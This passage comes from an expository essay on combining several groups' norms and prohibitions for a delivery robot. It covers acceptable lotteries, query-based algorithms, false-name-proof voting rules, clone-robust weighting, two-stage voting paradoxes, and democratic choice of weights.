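No single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders. Stakeholders 2 and 3 reject option 1, stakeholder 3 rejects option 2, and stakeholders 1 and 2 reject option 3. But all three accept the mixture. Its value to stakeholder 1, for example, is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64, just above the minimum of 0.6.

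Mixing doesn't always work. If there are two options and two people each require a different one to be chosen at least 60 percent of the time, no lottery can satisfy both.

### Finding the mixture with yes-or-no questions

The algorithm starts with no information about stakeholders' values or thresholds, and it can only propose lotteries for them to accept or reject. Their answers still provide a lot of information, because the lotteries a stakeholder accepts all lie on one side of a flat boundary.

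Stakeholder 3 rejects options 1 and 2 but accepts option 3. To find how much of option 3 is enough, the algorithm asks about mixtures of options 1 and 3, halving the range each time. If all values and thresholds are multiples of 0.1, eight questions leave only one possible fraction, 1/8, or 12.5 percent. A second search between options 2 and 3 gives the same figure. With nineteen questions, including one about each single option, the algorithm therefore learns everything relevant about stakeholder 3, which is that the mixture must contain at least 12.5 percent of option 3.

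Learning every stakeholder's boundary this way takes on the order of $nm\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions for $n$ stakeholders, $m$ options and precision $\varepsilon$. Choo and colleagues' deterministic algorithm often needs fewer. It proposes a lottery that satisfies the boundaries learned so far and asks the remaining stakeholders about it. When somebody says no, it learns that person's boundary and makes a new proposal. The following bounds leave out constant factors:

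| | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Deterministic algorithm, worst case | $n^2 + nm\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Randomized algorithm, on average | $nm\log n + \min\{n,\, m^3\log n\}\cdot m\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Least that any always-correct algorithm needs in the worst case | $(n-\min\{n,m\}) + (\min\{n,m\}-1)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

Every stakeholder must answer at least one question before the algorithm can approve a lottery, because anyone skipped might reject everything. The randomized version helps when there are many stakeholders and few options, since it learns only a small fraction of the boundaries. For three groups in a building, the simplest method is good enough. With four actions and a precision of 0.1, it needs at most 28 questions per group.

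If no lottery works, the algorithm can prove it without asking more questions by naming at most $m$ stakeholders whose standards conflict. The bound comes from Helly's theorem, which concerns when convex sets share a point. This proof is more useful than a robot that stands still, because the designer learns whom to bring together. The algorithm also finds three-way conflicts that checking every pair would miss. Choo and colleagues treat such a proof as a reason to add better options to the menu, since searching the old one for longer would be pointless.

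The designer could settle for a lottery that as many stakeholders as possible accept. Finding one is NP-hard in general, even when all the values are known, but with three groups it is easy to check every combination by hand.

Requiring unanimity also restores the unlimited veto, because a stakeholder with a high enough threshold rejects every lottery. Choo and colleagues leave aside whether people might overstate their thresholds to get their way. The proportional veto limits such pressure, but it overrules some groups.

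### Limits and outright bans

The approach depends on stakeholders judging a lottery by its expected value, which is plausible for some objections. If B minds robots in the lift because they slow people down, halving the number of rides roughly halves the harm. The earlier mixture of 10 percent courtyard, 50 percent lift and 40 percent waiting worked on this basis, since each group had agreed to tolerate some violations.

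A group that forbids an act outright accepts a lottery only if the act has zero probability. The model can represent such a group by giving permitted options a value of 1, forbidden ones a value of 0, and the group a threshold of 1. If every group is like this, mixing doesn't help, because all the groups must permit each option in an acceptable mixture, and any such option would be acceptable alone. Absolute prohibitions therefore lead back to the union rule and its deadlock between B and C at the junction.

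One absolute ban can rule out a compromise. In the three-option example, stakeholder 1 accepts a mixture only if it contains at least as much of option 1 as of option 3, and stakeholder 3 requires at least 12.5 percent of option 3. Any acceptable mixture therefore uses option 1 at least 12.5 percent of the time. A solution still exists if a fourth stakeholder tolerates option 1 up to that share, but not if the fourth stakeholder forbids it altogether. The proof that no solution exists in that case uses the constraints of stakeholders 1, 3 and 4.

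Expected value may also be the wrong standard for a group that tolerates occasional violations. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) distinguishes between judging a policy by a single run and judging it by totals over many runs. Someone who works beside the courtyard every day experiences the total, so halving the number of crossings is an improvement for them. A visitor who comes once either encounters a crossing robot or does not, and a low average over other runs does not help that visitor.

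Yes-or-no questions can help the designer tell a limit from a ban, which records of behavior rarely do. The designer could ask B whether the robot may take the lift on half its trips, then on a tenth, then on one in a hundred. If B says yes to one of these shares, the robot can mix lift rides with waiting up to that share. If B still says no at one in a hundred, the designer should assume B bans the lift entirely and decide whether that ban binds the robot before looking for a mixture.

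## How the groups are drawn and weighted

So far, the robot's designer has worked from a fixed list of groups. Somebody had to divide the people in the building into three groups and weight each group equally. Changing either decision can change what the robot does, even if nobody's norms change.

### Listing a group twice

Suppose group C's members work in two departments, and the designer enters each department as a separate group with C's prohibitions:

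| Action | Objections, C listed once | Objections, C listed twice | Strict majority, C listed once | Strict majority, C listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the courtyard | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | forbids | permits |
| Cut through the queue | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | forbids | forbids |
| Share the lift | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | permits | permits |
| Wait in the corridor | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 | permits | permits |

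The union rule still forbids all four actions and the intersection rule still forbids only the queue, because repeating a set changes neither a union nor an intersection. But a strict majority of four groups is three, and only two object to the courtyard, so the robot now crosses it instead of taking the lift. If the designer lets a tie forbid an action, the courtyard stays forbidden, but so is waiting, although only C's members object to it. Averages have the same weakness. With the costs from the section on weighing objections, counting C twice changes the action with the lowest average from waiting to crossing the courtyard.

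Fioravanti and Massó (2024), in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, study rules for choosing a set of objects, in this case prohibitions. They require that every set be a possible outcome, that no voter gain by lying, and that no voter gain by casting the same vote again under another name (false-name-proofness). Only two rules for each object meet these requirements. The union rule chooses the object if at least one voter wants it, and the intersection rule chooses it only if every voter does. The designer may pick a different rule for each prohibition, and could therefore let any group ban cutting through the queue but require unanimity for everything else, without any group gaining from duplicate votes.

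The result assumes that whether a group wants one prohibition doesn't depend on which others are in force. Suppose the only undecided prohibitions are on using the lift and on waiting. B wants to ban the lift, but not if waiting is also banned, because the robot would then cross the courtyard. If C objects to waiting, B does better under the union rule by abstaining. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, prove that once voters can have any such preferences, no rule can discourage both repeated votes and abstention if it also allows every outcome, treats all objects (here, prohibitions) alike and depends only on each voter's favorite set.

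Adding randomness to the voting rule helps little. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a 2008 result by Conitzer about rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, never leave anyone worse off for voting, and give no advantage to anyone who casts extra votes. Apart from ignoring the votes, such a rule can only draw two options at random, pick the one that everybody prefers, and flip a coin if people disagree. With the groups' rankings from the Borda example, the robot would take the lift on a third of trips, wait on a third, and cross the courtyard on a third.

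Immunity to duplicates is also a drawback if C's two departments are separate communities that reached the same view independently, because the second objection arguably should count. The union and intersection rules can't take it into account, since they treat one objection the same as fifty, unless the fifty include everyone. A rule that counts objections needs some outside check that each entry on the list is a separate group.

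### Sharing weight among similar groups

In voting theory, a "clone" is usually a repeated option, such as the second courtyard path that changed the Borda winner. A rule is independent of clones if adding one doesn't change how the other options fare. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) tested a version of this property by having language models write answers to one prompt and compare them. Adding near-copies of some answers changed the rewards from standard training significantly more than the rewards from their method, which gives similar answers less weight.

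*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that people can easily copy an AI model's responses, or the whole model, and make small changes. They could do the same with learned models of groups. A company that wants a faster robot could fine-tune C's model in five slightly different ways and enter the results as five groups.

In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) propose a weighting method that could limit this. Their main application is a benchmark of many tests, where each test counts as a voter and similar tests should share some of their influence. The designer chooses a measure of distance between tests, and a formula turns the distances into weights.

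A natural requirement is that near-copies together get the weight one of them would get alone. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this can give similar voters very different weights. Suppose one group stands apart from three others that nearly agree. If the three are equally far from one another, each gets 1/6 of the total weight. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the third gets 1/4 and the other two get 1/8 each, however small the differences among the three are. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore require only that adding a near-copy not noticeably change the weights of distant voters.

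A more basic objection is that a majority vote is supposed to count separate groups of people even when they agree, whereas similar tests in a benchmark are redundant. If distance is the number of actions on which two groups disagree, A and B are 1 apart, A and C are 2 apart, and B and C are 3 apart, so A and B are the closest to duplicates. If they shared one weight and C kept the other, objections to the courtyard would carry half of the total weight, and a rule that needs a strict majority to forbid an action would permit crossing. The designer should merge two entries only with evidence that they have the same members or the same data source.

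### Voting in two stages

Even with no duplicates, the result can depend on how the designer divides people into groups. Suppose nine people form three groups of three, and five of them forbid an action: all three members of one group and one member of each of the others. A majority of the nine people forbids the action, but if each group first decides by majority, two of the three groups permit it.

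The table shows what the other combinations give:

| A group forbids the action if | Union over groups | Majority of groups | Intersection over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| any member does | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| most members do | forbids | permits | permits |
| all members do | forbids | permits | permits |

The bottom row is common in practice, because a method that learns from a group's pooled records can usually forbid only what no member has done. If the designer uses the same rule at both stages, whether union or intersection, the group boundaries make no difference, because the result is the same as applying that rule to all nine people at once.

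When each group decides by majority, the union over groups always forbids this action, because at least one of the three groups must contain two or more of the five objectors. The intersection over groups always permits it, because forbidding it would require two objectors in every group, or six people. The group boundaries affect the result only under the majority of groups. If the designer divided the nine people at random, that rule would permit the action 21 percent of the time. A designer who knew everyone's views and wanted a faster robot could choose one of those divisions, so the designer should settle the boundaries before anyone looks at the prohibitions.

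With groups of equal size, such a reversal requires a fairly close vote. An action is permitted only if at least half of the groups permit it, and a group permits it only if at least half of its members do. At least a quarter of all the people must therefore favor permitting it. If more than three quarters object, the action is forbidden however the people are divided. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports the same fraction for Anscombe's paradox, in which most voters are on the losing side of most issues. The paradox cannot occur if the winning majorities average at least three quarters.

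*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a similar reversal called the Ostrogorski paradox, in which most voters support a party even though, on most issues, a majority disagrees with it. Suppose one group forbids the lift, the courtyard and waiting, a second forbids only the lift, and a third forbids only the courtyard. If the groups vote on each action separately, a majority forbids the lift and the courtyard, so the robot waits. If they instead choose between forbidding all three actions and permitting all three, the second and third groups choose to permit them, because that matches their views on two of the three actions. The robot then crosses the courtyard.

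Which count is better depends partly on why the members of a group agree. Suppose all nine people are trying to follow one norm, each is right 80 percent of the time, and the prior probability that the action is prohibited is 50 percent. If their errors are independent, five objections against four permissions make it 80 percent likely that the action is prohibited. But if the three members of the unanimous group learned the rule from the same supervisor, their objections count as one. The count is then three objections against four permissions, so the probability falls to 20 percent and the majority of groups gives the better answer.

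When people hold different norms, voting by group makes sense if the norm belongs to the community, as with a religious congregation's rules for its own hall. Counting people individually is more natural for a preference such as wanting a quiet courtyard, which seems to belong to the people who sit there.

### Grounds for weights

A designer can also give the groups unequal weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and forbid an action if

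$$\sum_{i \,:\, (s,a)\in F_i} w_i > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This matters only for rules that count or average. The union and intersection rules ignore the weights, provided that every group has some. The table applies four grounds for weighting to the junction, using made-up figures:

| Ground | Weights of A, B and C | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|
| One group, one vote | a third each | takes the lift |
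| Population: 50, 30 and 120 people | 25%, 15%, 60% | crosses the courtyard |
| People affected | courtyard: 50%, 20%, 30%; lift: 20%, 60%, 20%; corridor: 30%, 50%, 20% | waits |
| Reliability of the learned models: 80%, 60% and 95% | 29%, 9%, 62% | crosses the courtyard |

Giving each group one vote assumes that the groups are distinct and have equal standing. It gives members of small groups more influence per person, and a group can gain a second vote by splitting in two.

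Weighting by population removes the reward for splitting, because two halves of C have the same total weight as C. It assumes that each person counts equally and that a group's members agree. If members disagree, the two-stage problem remains. The three groups of three have equal populations, so weighting them by size changes nothing. A group's power can also differ from its share of the weight. With 60 percent of the weight, C decides every question, however A and B vote. With weights of 49, 49 and 2 percent, any two groups form a majority, so the smallest has as much power as the others.

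When groups hold different norms, weighting by the number of people affected is the easiest to justify, since it gives the most say to those who have to live with the action. The weights change from place to place, as they should. But the designer has to measure who is affected, and counting who is present can mislead. If B's members stop using the lift because of the robot, their share of the passengers falls, and so does their say over robots in lifts. Counting the riders from before the robot arrived would avoid this. Head counts also give too little weight to people who depend on a place more than others do, such as the wheelchair users at the ramp. A consent rule, which gives special weight to the affected group's objections, protects them better.

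Weighting groups by reliability assumes the error reading, on which there is a shared norm that groups can get wrong. If each group's verdict is right with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, its best weight is proportional to $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. But the designer usually knows how well each model predicts its own group's behavior, not how often the group's verdicts are right. C's model may score 95 percent because most of the cameras are near C's offices. That score shows that the robot can predict C well, but it isn't evidence that C understands the shared norm better than B does.

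If the groups hold different norms, the reliability of their models is a bad basis for weighting them, because B would have less influence just because the designer collected too little data about it. The accuracy of B's model should affect how confident the robot is that B objects, and low accuracy is a reason to collect more records or ask B's members.

### Groups found in the data

People can say which group they belong to, or an algorithm can sort them by their behavior. Halpern and colleagues report that developers who train several reward models typically cluster annotators by demographics or inferred preferences, then fit one model to each cluster. Qiao and colleagues' method for separating unlabeled demonstrations also sorts by behavior.

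Sorting people by behavior can reveal differences that labels hide, since people of the same age or profession may follow quite different norms. An algorithm may also find a group that nobody had named, such as people who avoid the corridor at shift changes.

But the number of clusters usually depends on a setting. Suppose the designer merges groups that disagree on at most one action. A and B become one group, which forbids the two actions they both forbid, the courtyard and the queue. C does not object to the courtyard, so only one of the two groups does. That is not a strict majority, so the robot may cross. If the designer keeps all three groups separate, a majority forbids the courtyard. If the designer puts everyone in one group that decides by the original two-of-three vote, that group forbids it too. Only the intermediate setting opens the courtyard, and nothing in the data shows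 that this setting is wrong.

Giving each cluster one vote also ignores how many people are in it. If an algorithm sorts nine people by whether they object to an action or permit it, the two clusters tie whether the split is five to four or eight to one. Clusters should therefore be weighted by size, while equal votes make more sense for communities that exist independently of the vote.

Another drawback is that people in a cluster may not know they belong to it. If they don't, they can't choose a representative, correct a mistaken prohibition or explain why they avoid something. Self-described groups can do all of this, though some people belong to several groups and others to none. A designer could use clusters to find possible groups and then ask their members whether the description fits.

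### Several agreements and one robot

The method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues forms several agreements instead of one consensus. It links two people only if both can tolerate the difference between their value systems. Each person then moves towards a compromise with the people they are linked to, and the method adds or drops links as views shift. At the end, each group that is still connected shares an agreement.

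In the Dutch energy consultation, the lowest tolerance produced 45 groups, one large and the others much smaller. Raising the tolerance eventually reduced the number to eight, then three, then one. If 23 of the 45 groups had only one member each and every group had one vote, those 23 people could outvote the other 853. The method is meant to let people say how far they are willing to move, but in this test the researchers calculated limits from the distances between participants and gave everyone the same limits. The 45 groups therefore don't show how many agreements the participants themselves would have accepted.

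In a second test, the researchers treated each of 36 countries in the European Values Study as one participant, which already gives small and large countries equal weight. The countries formed 11 groups, then 2, then 1. At the two-group stage, one group was mostly Eastern European countries plus Italy and Portugal, and the other was mostly Western European countries.

To some extent, a robot can follow different agreements in different places, because a single policy can depend on where the robot is and who is nearby. It could follow one agreement on B's floor and another in C's offices, but in a lift carrying members of both groups, it would have to choose between them.

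Language models have more options than robots for using a set of reward models. Halpern and colleagues list several: show the user several answers, combine the answers into one statement, pick the reward model that fits the user's stated preferences, or choose a reward model at random. A robot at a junction can't show people several actions and let each person choose one. It could choose at random, but like random dictatorship, that would often break some group's prohibitions.

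Several agreements can still help the designer see where people disagree. In the Dutch consultation with eight groups, one group ranked becoming the country's sustainable energy provider first among six options and another ranked it last, a conflict that a single average would have hidden. Comparing groups can also reveal common ground. Both groups of countries rated divorce more favorably than adoption by same-sex couples, although they differed on how acceptable each was. For the robot, eight agreements would be easier to discuss than 876 individual views, but somebody would still need a rule for combining them.

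### Who decides?

Bachmann and colleagues argue that the weights given to different groups may need to change between stages of an AI system's development, and that these choices should be made democratically. They suggest a deliberative council advised by experts, so that technical arguments can't override what the public wants. Where the public lacks the necessary expertise, advocacy organizations, civil society groups or regulators could represent it.

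The examples in this section support their concern. A designer can open or close the courtyard by splitting C, merging A and B or changing the weights, and can give a plausible technical reason for each. The designer's employer also benefits from fast deliveries. The people in the building can better judge whether C's two departments are really one community, and they are more likely to accept a rule they helped choose.

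However, choosing a council's members raises the same problem. Giving each group one seat requires a list of groups. Drawing residents at random avoids the need for a list, but it can leave out small groups. If wheelchair users make up 2 percent of the people in the building, a random panel of twenty has a 67 percent chance of including none. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that identifying and empowering marginalized people takes institutional work that their formal framework can't replace.

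The case for legal authority is strongest here. Access to a ramp shouldn't depend on whether a council remembers to list wheelchair users as a group or whether those users win a vote. A law can guarantee access in every building, and a court can hear a complaint if a robot blocks a ramp. Experts also have a legitimate role in the technical questions, such as whether two groups' models share the same errors or whether a proposed rule would leave the robot with no permitted action, because they can test for these problems.

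Expertise in machine learning isn't enough to decide whether A's wish for quiet should outweigh C's wish for a shortcut, and few laws cover robots in courtyards. It would be reasonable for the law to set the protections that no vote may remove, for experts to report what each partition and rule would do, and for the people affected to choose among the remaining options.

The groups should choose a rule with many situations in mind. If they knew that the rule would apply only at this junction, choosing a rule would amount to choosing an action. A and C would support the two-of-three vote because it sends the robot to the lift, and B would support the union rule with waiting as the fallback. If the rule covers a year of deliveries in different places, each group is less able to tell which rule will favor it, so it has more reason to look for a fair one.

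The designer can also narrow what needs deciding by checking the robot's choices under several reasonable partitions and sets of weights. The robot is not allowed to cut through the queue under any of those tried here, so nobody needs to debate how the groups are drawn to settle that. Whether it may cross the courtyard depends on which partition and weights are used, so that is the question to bring to the council.
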